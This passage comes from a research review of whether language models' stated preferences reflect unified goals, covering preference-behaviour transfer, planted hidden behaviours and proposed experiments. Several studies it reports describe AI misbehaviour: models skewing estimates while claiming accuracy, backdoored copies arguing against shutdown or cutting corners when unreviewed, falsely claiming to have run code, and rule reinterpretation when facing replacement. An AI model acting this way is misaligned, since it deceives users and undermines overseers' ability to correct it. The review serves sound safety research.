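Hägele and colleagues' measure has a similar limit, because it measures bias as distance from a correct answer that someone has specified. For safety questions without set answers, they could only convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measure how much those numbers varied. Replies might hardly vary because the model is pursuing a firm goal, following a habit learned in training or repeating a stock phrase.

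Widely varying replies are somewhat easier to interpret. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. This is hard to reconcile with a strong and stable goal of staying switched on, at least in its stated preferences. But they chose this question as an illustration because its answers were among the most variable in the set, so we can't infer from it how the model usually responds.

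## Do the preferences a model states guide what it does elsewhere?

If a model has a unified goal, the ranking it gives in forced choices should also influence the advice it gives, how hard it works and what it does with tools, even when nobody asks about its preferences. If the model is only good at answering questions about preferences, the ranking needn't influence anything except those answers.

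A fair test measures the model's preference ranking and its behaviour in separate conversations. Wang and colleagues studied task choices that have consequences, but the prompt still asks the model to pick one of two options, so these choices can't show whether the ranking guides what the model does when it isn't asked to choose.

### Advice and refusals

Models' stated preferences predict their advice very well. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers. Each model chose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate queries, it advised a user on which of two recipients to give to. Across the models, the correlation between the ranking from these choices and the ranking from the advice was 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation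 between the amounts and their preferences was 0.80 to 0.91.

Slama and colleagues also had each model list the 36 recipients in order of preference, and those lists correlated with the pairwise rankings at 0.91 to 0.92. The models' advice therefore matched their preferences about as closely as two measurements of those preferences matched each other. A match this close may mean that "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question for a model, which could answer both from one estimate of how worthy each recipient is. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which the researchers accept may have invited the models to use their own preferences.

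Refusals are a better test because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The researchers counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer about donations. All five models refused more often for recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But the rankings may not cause the refusals. Safety training could make a model wary of controversial groups, so that it both ranks them low and hesitates to recommend them.

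The link also didn't always hold when the task changed. The same models answered reading questions in a competition whose winnings would go to one of the recipients. Model C again refused more for recipients it ranked lower (0.69). Model D had done the same in the earlier task, but here it refused more for recipients it ranked higher (−0.54). Model E showed no clear pattern, and the other two didn't refuse. Separate dispositions for separate situations would explain these differences between tasks more easily than one set of priorities.

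### Choices in particular situations

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 situations from Reddit posts. The questionnaire gives scores for ten values, such as benevolence, security and power. In each situation, models chose among four actions, each written to express a different value. The average correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants.

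In this study, every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or higher in the Reddit situations. Agreement on the questionnaire was lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average correlation with the other models was 0.70. Wang and colleagues summarise the study as finding near-perfect agreement between models in their stated values, but this is true only of the Reddit situations.

The models' choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average human choices, plausibly because many of the situations have a sensible answer. Almost anyone advising on a family dispute will often recommend something kind, whatever they value most, so these choices may be weak evidence of what the adviser values. The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise, because it is based on only ten values and has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. Picking a written action for a stranger's dilemma is also still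 a stated preference.

Misreading the options doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models for the action that best expressed it, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. The breadth of the questionnaire may matter more. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* criticises earlier studies that found gaps between self-reports and behaviour for relying on broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour weakly even in humans.

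Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, looked at a much more specific kind of decision. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability $p$ that the patient had a condition. Separately, they asked the model to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. A decision-maker who wants to keep expected costs low compares three numbers:

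$$\text{ill: }(1-p)\,c_{FP}\qquad \text{not ill: }p\,c_{FN}\qquad \text{defer: }c_{\text{defer}}$$

Here $c_{FP}$ is the penalty for a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the penalty for a missed case, and $c_{\text{defer}}$ the penalty for not deciding. Suppose these are 1, 4 and 0.5. At a 30% probability of illness, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing illness falls to 0.4, so diagnosing is best.

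The researchers fitted the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the model what penalties it would use. The table shows how often its decisions were the best ones under each set. For the last column, the researchers gave the model, in the prompt, the probability it had stated in a separate conversation, then fitted the penalties again.

| Model | Costs the model reports | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
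|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Yamin and colleagues call the consistency in the middle column "substantial but imperfect". The column probably overstates that consistency, because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match those same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferring would reproduce even if the models weren't weighing errors carefully. The fitted costs did help predict how much a model's decisions would improve when the prompt told it which costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56.

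The last column suggests that part of the inconsistency is a failure of competence. Decisions became much more consistent when the prompt included the model's own probability, even though this added no new medical information. However, the fitted costs also changed, and the models became less willing to defer. Stating the probability therefore seems to have changed what the models aimed for as well as how reliably they aimed for it.

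The poor match between a model's choices and the trade-offs it reports is weaker evidence against stable priorities than it seems, because a model could make trade-offs consistently without being able to describe them. Similarly, a doctor with steady habits might not know how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed case.

Poor planning can also lead a model to act against its preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) controlled for this by predicting only the final round of each game, when no later decision depends on the move. The predictions used preferences fitted to the models' answers outside the games. Predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

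### Working harder for a preferred outcome

Slama and colleagues also used the competition to test effort. Models answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages for each recipient. Two models were more accurate when a recipient they liked would benefit, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One tended to be less accurate for recipients it liked, and two showed no relationship. The correlations look large because averaging over thousands of questions makes even tiny differences visible. In Model C, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5% across recipients.

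The researchers then compared how each model performed for its five favourite and five least favourite recipients on tasks that required tools: 53 from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. They found no significant effect, but they say the test was too small to detect a weak one. If we treat the runs as independent, the margin of error is up to about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench, so the test would not detect an effect as small as Model C's. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so we can learn little from the results about whether models adjust their effort after thinking about who benefits.

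Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested incentives more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The test worked as follows:

1. Find each model's own ranking of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities or religions, saving animals, or adopting a policy.
2. Ask the model for a piece of writing and say that a sponsor will fund a certain outcome if the piece wins a competition.
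3. Repeat the request with only the outcome changed, so that one version offers something from the top third of the ranking and the other something from the bottom third.
4. Have three other models judge which piece is better without seeing what the sponsor offered.

The writing tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman made 8,400 comparisons and ran other versions to check that the models' work could vary at all.

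| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort added | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no clear effect for any model on any task. The interval allows a small average effect of up to 3.6 points above an even split, while the plea for effort had an effect of almost 27 points. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the same study, notes that the rankings included some disturbing preferences, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. These preferences were consistent enough to predict hidden choices, but offering the favoured lives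 as a prize didn't improve the writing.

### Why the incentive might have failed

On most of the tasks, the models had room to improve, but offering them a preferred outcome didn't make their work better. The plea for effort had beaten the ordinary prompt, but when Zhou and Ackerman compared the high-ranked outcomes with that same prompt, the outcomes won only 48.6% of the time. However, the plea may not have drawn out the kind of unused ability that Everitt and colleagues tried to measure. It also made the writing longer, by an average of 66 words in the incident reports, so the models may have understood it as a request for fuller work.

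Small stakes also don't seem to explain the result. The version written for the higher-ranked outcome was no more likely to win when the two outcomes were further apart in the model's ranking. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

Disbelief is harder to rule out. A model could reasonably doubt that a sponsor will save 1,000 people from terminal illness because of an essay competition. The harmful outcomes were no more believable, and they still made the writing worse, so the models weren't ignoring the sponsor. But training may teach a model to hold back whenever a prompt mentions a harmful cause, real or not. The worse writing therefore shows that the models reacted to the text, but not that they expected the outcomes to happen.

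Another possibility is that the model is obedient. If training has taught it to do good work for every user, it will write the abstract just as well for an outcome it ranks low. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences in this way, and that the preferences could reappear where the instructions are ambiguous. They also suggest an alternative, that the rankings reflect learned associations which are enough to produce consistent answers but too shallow to affect effort.

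Contextual values would also produce this pattern, if questions about which lives to save trigger one disposition and requests for an essay trigger another. But obedience would produce much the same results, because an obedient model can act on its preferences when asked for advice but not when asked to write well. The null result is strong evidence that these rankings didn't motivate these seven models on four writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman go beyond that result when they conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences "are not necessarily a safety concern", since a preference that doesn't affect effort might still affect advice.

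### Preferences that appear against instructions

If a model's preferences influence its choices even when a user has asked it to set them aside, obedience can't explain that influence. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to settle a disagreement among friends by picking one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

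The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 tools that could supply randomness. With a clock, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often read the time first and then decided which digits would mean which activity. With a coin flip, it fell to 0.14. Assigning heads to the first option is an obvious rule, so the model has less room to choose a convenient one after seeing the result.

This is better evidence of transfer than the donation advice, since the second prompt asks for something other than a preference. But the preference ratings might measure what the model thinks is good for the user. When Betley and colleagues also collected ratings of user welfare, the preference ratings usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too closely related to rule this out. For Claude Opus 4.8 at one reasoning level, the user welfare ratings explained the picks better.

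In another of their experiments, a user asked for an accurate estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. An unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side about half the time. Those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. Some models kept adjusting their assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while writing in their reasoning that they were being accurate.

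The effect was as strong, or nearly as strong, when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. So the models weren't acting only on a ranking of charitable causes. They might habitually steer answers towards whatever seems nicer, and training could produce that habit without any larger goal.

Unlike Zhou and Ackerman, Betley and colleagues also found differences in effort. They asked models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient through a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were fewer than 20 recipients, so the weakest correlation could easily be due to chance.

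Preferences may have more influence in the Bitcoin task because nobody told the models how long to keep trying. The outcome is also part of the task, whereas writing a grant abstract is the same work whoever benefits from the prize. However, reluctance about controversial recipients could again explain both the low ratings and why models gave up early. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Trump Campaign in 47 of 50 runs. The researchers excluded outright refusals from the count, but a model that is close to refusing may also give up sooner.

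Even a firm link between ratings and behaviour could come from the assistant persona, since a model that plays the same character in a questionnaire and a payment task should favour the same recipients in both. Researchers could test this by changing the character, as Gilg and colleagues did with Gemma. If the model then persisted for different recipients, the link would come from the persona. If it persisted for the same ones, that would be better evidence of priorities that don't depend on the persona.

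### Does the link get stronger with capability?

If models become more coherent because their goals are strengthening, their preference rankings should also predict more of their behaviour as they become more capable. No study has tested this on as wide a range of models as the 23 that Mazeika and colleagues used, and Slama and colleagues leave the question to future work. Zhou and Ackerman found no incentive effect in any model they tested, from the small Qwen3.5 9B upwards, but they did not test the newest frontier models because of the cost.

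The results from Betley and colleagues don't suggest that bias simply rises with general ability. In the betting experiment, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed far more than any difference in general ability would lead us to expect. Qwen3.6 was much less biased than Qwen3.5, and Kimi K2.6 less than Kimi K2.5. Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning levels, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in the random picks when they used the most reasoning.

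This decline could occur without preferences weakening, because a model that reasons for longer may be better at giving an accurate estimate or a random choice when a user asks for one. Greater competence could therefore hide a preference in these tests while making the same preference look more orderly in a questionnaire.

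## What would an experiment that holds competence fixed look like?

Ability affects nearly every measure of a model's preferences, so a test for goals has to compare equally able models or correct for differences in ability. Correcting takes less work, because researchers only need to ask existing models neutral factual questions as a baseline, in addition to the preference questions.

### Adjusting for the neutral questions

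The usual tool is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities would move together if a third stayed the same. With $K$ for capability, $H$ for preference coherence and $N$ for neutral-question consistency, the formula is

$$r_{KH\cdot N}=\frac{r_{KH}-r_{KN}\,r_{HN}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{KN}^2)(1-r_{HN}^2)}}$$

Suppose that across 20 models, coherence correlates with capability at 0.67, about the strength of the trend that Wang and colleagues found for preference cycles. Suppose also that each correlates with neutral-question consistency at 0.8, a made-up figure. The partial correlation between coherence and capability, with neutral-question consistency held fixed, is then $(0.67-0.64)/0.36$, or about 0.08, so nearly all of the trend disappears, as the competence explanation predicts.

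But 20 models are too few to show whether a trend remains. The 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.52, so the data fit a strong remaining trend, no trend, or a moderate trend in the opposite direction. Researchers would need about 86 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the two correlations with the neutral questions. It would be 0.25 if both were 0.75 instead of 0.8, and −0.19 if both were 0.85.

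A noisy set of neutral questions can also create a false sign of goals. Suppose competence explains the whole trend, and a perfect measure of neutral-question consistency would correlate at 0.82 with both capability and coherence. The partial correlation between capability and coherence, controlling for that measure, would be about zero. If 30% of the variation in the actual measure is noise, both correlations fall to about 0.68, and the noise alone raises the partial correlation to 0.38.

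The subject of the quiz matters too. Chawla and colleagues asked about city populations and isotopes in the same format as their moral dilemmas, with four wordings and both orders for every pair. They expected cities to be the easier subject. But the answers of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, could be described with only one fitted ranking for isotopes, compared with nearly five for cities. Perhaps the model mostly guessed about isotopes, and a single noisy ranking can describe guesses well enough. Adjusting for one subject could give a very different answer from adjusting for the other, so it would be safer to use several.

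### What the adjustment removes

A perfect quiz and thousands of models would still leave a deeper difficulty. Let $G$ be how unified a model's goals are, and suppose that greater capability helps to unify them:

$$G=aK+u,\qquad H=dK+bG+e$$

Here $d$ is the direct effect of capability on coherence, through fewer misread questions for example, and $b$ is the effect of unified goals. The terms $u$ and $e$ stand for everything else. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

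$$H=(d+ab)K+bu+e$$

The product $ab$ is the effect that people worried about emergent goals are looking for, where capability unifies a model's goals and unified goals make its answers coherent. Holding capability fixed removes $ab$ along with $d$. Adjusting for consistency on neutral questions does much the same, because that consistency is a proxy for capability.

Suppose strong models score 10 points higher on coherence than weak ones, with 6 points coming from better reading and 4 from more unified goals. If researchers compare only equally able models, the whole gap disappears, and they may conclude that competence explains all 10 points. So capability can affect goals even when the partial correlation is zero. A positive partial correlation wouldn't prove that goals are responsible either, since developers might train their more capable models harder for consistency.

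Comparisons across laboratories are harder to interpret because the models differ in training method as well as size. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the eleven models with reasoning available average about 42 on the capability index, and the nine without it average about 26. Across all 20 models, capability had almost no correlation (−0.03) with choosing the shorter version of a creative job, but this overall figure hid opposite trends in the two groups. Results can also depend heavily on one company's models. The link between capability and avoiding tedious work was weakest, at 0.49, when the researchers left out Google's Gemini models.

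Comparing models of different sizes within one family helps. Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3 for this because its models share an architecture. But a family has only a handful of sizes, and its developer may have trained the small models on the large ones' answers.

### Giving two copies different goals

Researchers could instead create the difference in goals by training three copies of one base model. The first copy learns to favour saving water wherever the choice comes up, whether it is suggesting recipes, planning journeys or writing code for a factory. The second learns to save water in recipes, money on journeys and time in code. Both get the same number of examples, in the same format. The third copy, the control, gets the same amount of training on material that favours no particular goal.

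The researchers would then pick saved versions of the first two copies that do equally well on tests of ability and on neutral questions, and give them to testers who don't know which is which. If the testers can't tell the copies apart using a particular test, that test shouldn't count as evidence about goals in ordinary models. The researchers would need several pairs with different goals, but five might be enough, since testers who were only guessing would identify the single-goal copy in all five about 3% of the time.

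This design avoids the problem with $ab$, because the difference in goals comes from the training examples and not from a difference in ability.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came close to the first half of this experiment. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about how an AI should behave. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the second's explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical chats about cheese that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

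So researchers can give copies of one model different values that spread well beyond the subject of the copies' shared training. But each copy learned one value, and the proposed experiment also needs a copy whose values change with the context.

In another experiment, which is a looser match, Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on several versions of the same five rules. One version explained the values behind the rules, and another of the same length broke the rules into many subrules. The models then acted as a company's email agent and discovered that they might be replaced. Both additions improved behaviour compared with the bare rules. In Qwen 2.5, the rate at which models reinterpreted their rules to justify harm fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. This is at most suggestive evidence about how a unified set of priorities compares with separate triggers,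 since neither version trained a model to pursue different goals in different situations.

### Dispositions that ordinary tests miss

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest work to the copy with several goals. They trained five copies of Qwen3 8B, each of which misbehaved in its own way when its instructions implied that nobody would review the reply. For example, one left out obvious risks, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a partner model that behaved well whatever the instructions said.

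The researchers then tried ten standard tricks for drawing out hidden behaviour, with 100 replies per model for each trick. The tricks produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the altered copies and their partners. Two models can therefore look the same across many prompts and still have different dispositions, so if tests find no difference between matched copies, it may only be because they did not include the trigger.

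Retraining did separate them. Kane and colleagues trained both members of each pair on open examples of the bad behaviour, but updated only a small random share of the parameters. At a share of 5%, every altered copy picked up the behaviour more strongly than its partner. With too small a share neither learned anything, and with too large a share both learned it. To allow for differences in how well a model can learn a behaviour at all, they used the ratio

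$$R=\frac{\text{behaviour score after limited training}}{\text{behaviour score after full training}}$$

The ratio controls for ability in a way similar to Everitt and colleagues' control. In a larger model, Qwen3.6 35B, the ratio was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, which an earlier large search had found the model doing. It was zero for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

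This method could reveal the second copy's separate goals even if the testers didn't know what triggers them, though the testers would still need to guess which goals to look for. It can also miss some goals. All five altered copies struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the copy that already did so when it thought nobody was checking.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much bigger collection of models with known traits. It contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, appear only in certain contexts. These behaviours are habits rather than unified goals, but the results show that the way a model is trained can affect how easily its behaviour is detected. With its best tool, an automated investigator identified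 the behaviour in up to 87% of attempts on models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. If researchers trained one copy on documents and the other on conversations, their tests might detect the difference in training instead of the difference in goals.

### Getting the match right

Researchers also have to check that the copies learned their intended goals. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trains models towards chosen values, using 594 short descriptions of how a person might act on ten basic values. It then tests the models in a sensible order, with new survey questions first and separate benchmarks of behaviour second. A copy that fails the survey hasn't learned the value. If it passes the survey but fails the behaviour benchmarks, it may have learned only how to fill in the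 survey.

Equal amounts of training don't guarantee equal ability. The 2024 post *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies* describes an experiment with simple programs that drive a simulated taxi. Fifty programs trained on rewards attached only to final states, and another fifty on rewards scattered throughout the game, all for 1,000 practice rounds. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart, so the researchers used it to rate how goal-directed other programs were after training on the game's normal reward. Those programs looked goal-directed up to about 10,000 rounds of practice, but their ratings began to fall with more practice even though the reward stayed the same, which meant the ratings partly reflected ability. In hindsight, the researchers thought it might have been better to match the programs by how well each did on its own reward.

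Two copies could also get the same score on a general exam but differ in a particular skill. Researchers could match them more strictly, on each ability that the final tests require, by using subtasks like those of Everitt and colleagues. This takes a lot of data. If each copy answers about 90% of neutral questions correctly, researchers need roughly 1,700 questions per copy to estimate the difference between them to within two percentage points.

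Training can also have effects beyond the intended one. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them badly misaligned in general, and notes that even training in good values can have unexpected side effects. A copy trained to save water might also become thrifty, or gloomy about the climate. Testers could then tell the copies apart by a trait that has nothing to do with how unified their goals are. Using different goals in each pair would reduce this problem.

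The second copy might also end up with a single goal by accident. In a toy problem with two contexts and two actions, *Connect the Dots* (2026) splits a model's leaning towards one action into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{action 1})}{P(\text{action 2})}=\underbrace{w_1z_1-w_2z_2}_{\text{depends on the context}}+\underbrace{b_1-b_2}_{\text{the same everywhere}}$$

If the first action is right too often during training, the model can earn more reward by raising the part that is the same in every context, and it then favours that action even where it is wrong. A copy that saw far more recipes than journeys might learn to save water on journeys as well. Balanced training data should prevent this, at least in the toy problem, where the study proves that a model trained on sufficiently balanced tasks learns to respond to the context.

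Even if all this worked, the experiment would still be limited because the researchers implanted the goals. A goal that emerged in ordinary training might be weaker or less tidy than one instilled with thousands of examples, so a test that detects the implanted goal could still miss the emergent one.

### Changing one model at a time

Researchers can also keep a model's weights fixed and vary its noise, reasoning budget or persona. Any resulting change in the model's behavior can't come from new training.

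Combining several answers to each question reduces noise but, as Hägele and colleagues found, leaves the errors a model repeats. It is also hard to do with agents, because they usually can't undo their actions and try again.

Larger reasoning budgets also made errors slightly more consistent in their tests, except with Claude Sonnet 4. Companies don't publish how these budgets work, so outsiders can't be sure that only the amount of reasoning changed.

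A new persona can affect competence as well as preferences. A character described as lazy might get city populations wrong because carelessness suits the part. Every character should therefore answer the neutral questions too. If its preferences become less consistent but its factual answers get worse to the same degree, we can conclude little from the change in its preferences.

For each of these changes, researchers would compare the effect on preferences with the effect on neutral questions. The comparison depends on the scale they use. Suppose more reasoning raises the share of orderly answers from 60% to 75% on preference questions and from 90% to 95% on factual questions. The gain on preference questions is three times as large in percentage points, but the odds of an orderly answer roughly double in both cases, from 1.5 to 3 and from 9 to 19. This is another reason to match the neutral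 questions to the preference questions in difficulty.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "stable persona" means a character that the model plays with steady priorities until a prompt replaces it. A dagger (†) marks cells where a stable persona and a unified goal would lead to the same result.

| Explanation | Neutral questions | Fresh contexts | Persona change | Stronger versions of an option | Transfer to behaviour |
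|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | As orderly as preferences of similar difficulty | Ranking stays | No particular change in ranking; order stays similar | Win more often once the model can see they are better | None required |
| Tracking earlier answers | As orderly as preferences within one conversation | Order disappears | Later answers still fit earlier ones | Win more often only if earlier answers imply it | Only within the same conversation |
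| Consistency training | Also more orderly after the training | Ranking stays | Depends on which prompts the training covered | Little change beyond reduced noise | None required |
| Contextual values | Can be less orderly than preferences | Ranking stays if the situation does | Ranking changes if the character acts as a trigger | Win more often within one kind of situation | Only where the same disposition is active |
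| Stable persona | Can be less orderly than preferences † | Ranking stays † | Ranking changes with the character | Win more often † | Ranking guides behaviour † |
| Unified goal | Can be less orderly than preferences † | Ranking stays † | Ranking stays | Win more often † | Ranking guides behaviour † |

The predictions about neutral questions are the weakest. A model with a firm goal could also know every city's population, and its factual answers would then be as consistent as its preferences.

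A model that is good at taking surveys might pass the test with stronger versions of an option without wanting anything. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) uses checks from economics to assess answers that can't be marked right or wrong. The researchers gave six models a survey about paying for cleaner water. Economic theory predicts that demand falls as the price rises, and that willingness to pay responds to income and to the size of the improvement. Two older models failed the most basic check at a household income of $75,000, while the two newest passed every theoretical check that the researchers could score. Better survey-taking would explain that progress even if the models didn't care about cleaner water. The two newest models also differed on convergent validity, which is whether separate ways of measuring a value agree, so passing one kind of check doesn't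 guarantee passing another.

Of the five columns, only persona change can distinguish a unified goal from a stable persona, but a questionnaire is a poor way to measure it. A model with a goal of its own might answer in character when asked to play someone else, so its stated ranking would change while its goal stayed the same. The model should therefore play the new character while using tools to do a job. Researchers could calibrate this test with two more copies, one trained to save water only as the default assistant and the other trained to save water whichever character it plays. If both play a wasteful character while controlling an irrigation system, only the second should keep saving water. The test can't distinguish the two explanations if the default character is permanent.

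The transfer to behaviour column best separates a unified goal from contextual values, provided the test covers enough situations. An orderly ranking isn't enough, because the rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted hidden choices well but had no clear effect on how well the models wrote. Even successful transfer can mislead if researchers test only a few situations. If a copy with contextual values acts on the measured ranking in 80% of situations, ten situations chosen at random will all fit that ranking about 11% of the time. Researchers would need 14 situations to bring this below 5%, and more if the situations resemble one another.
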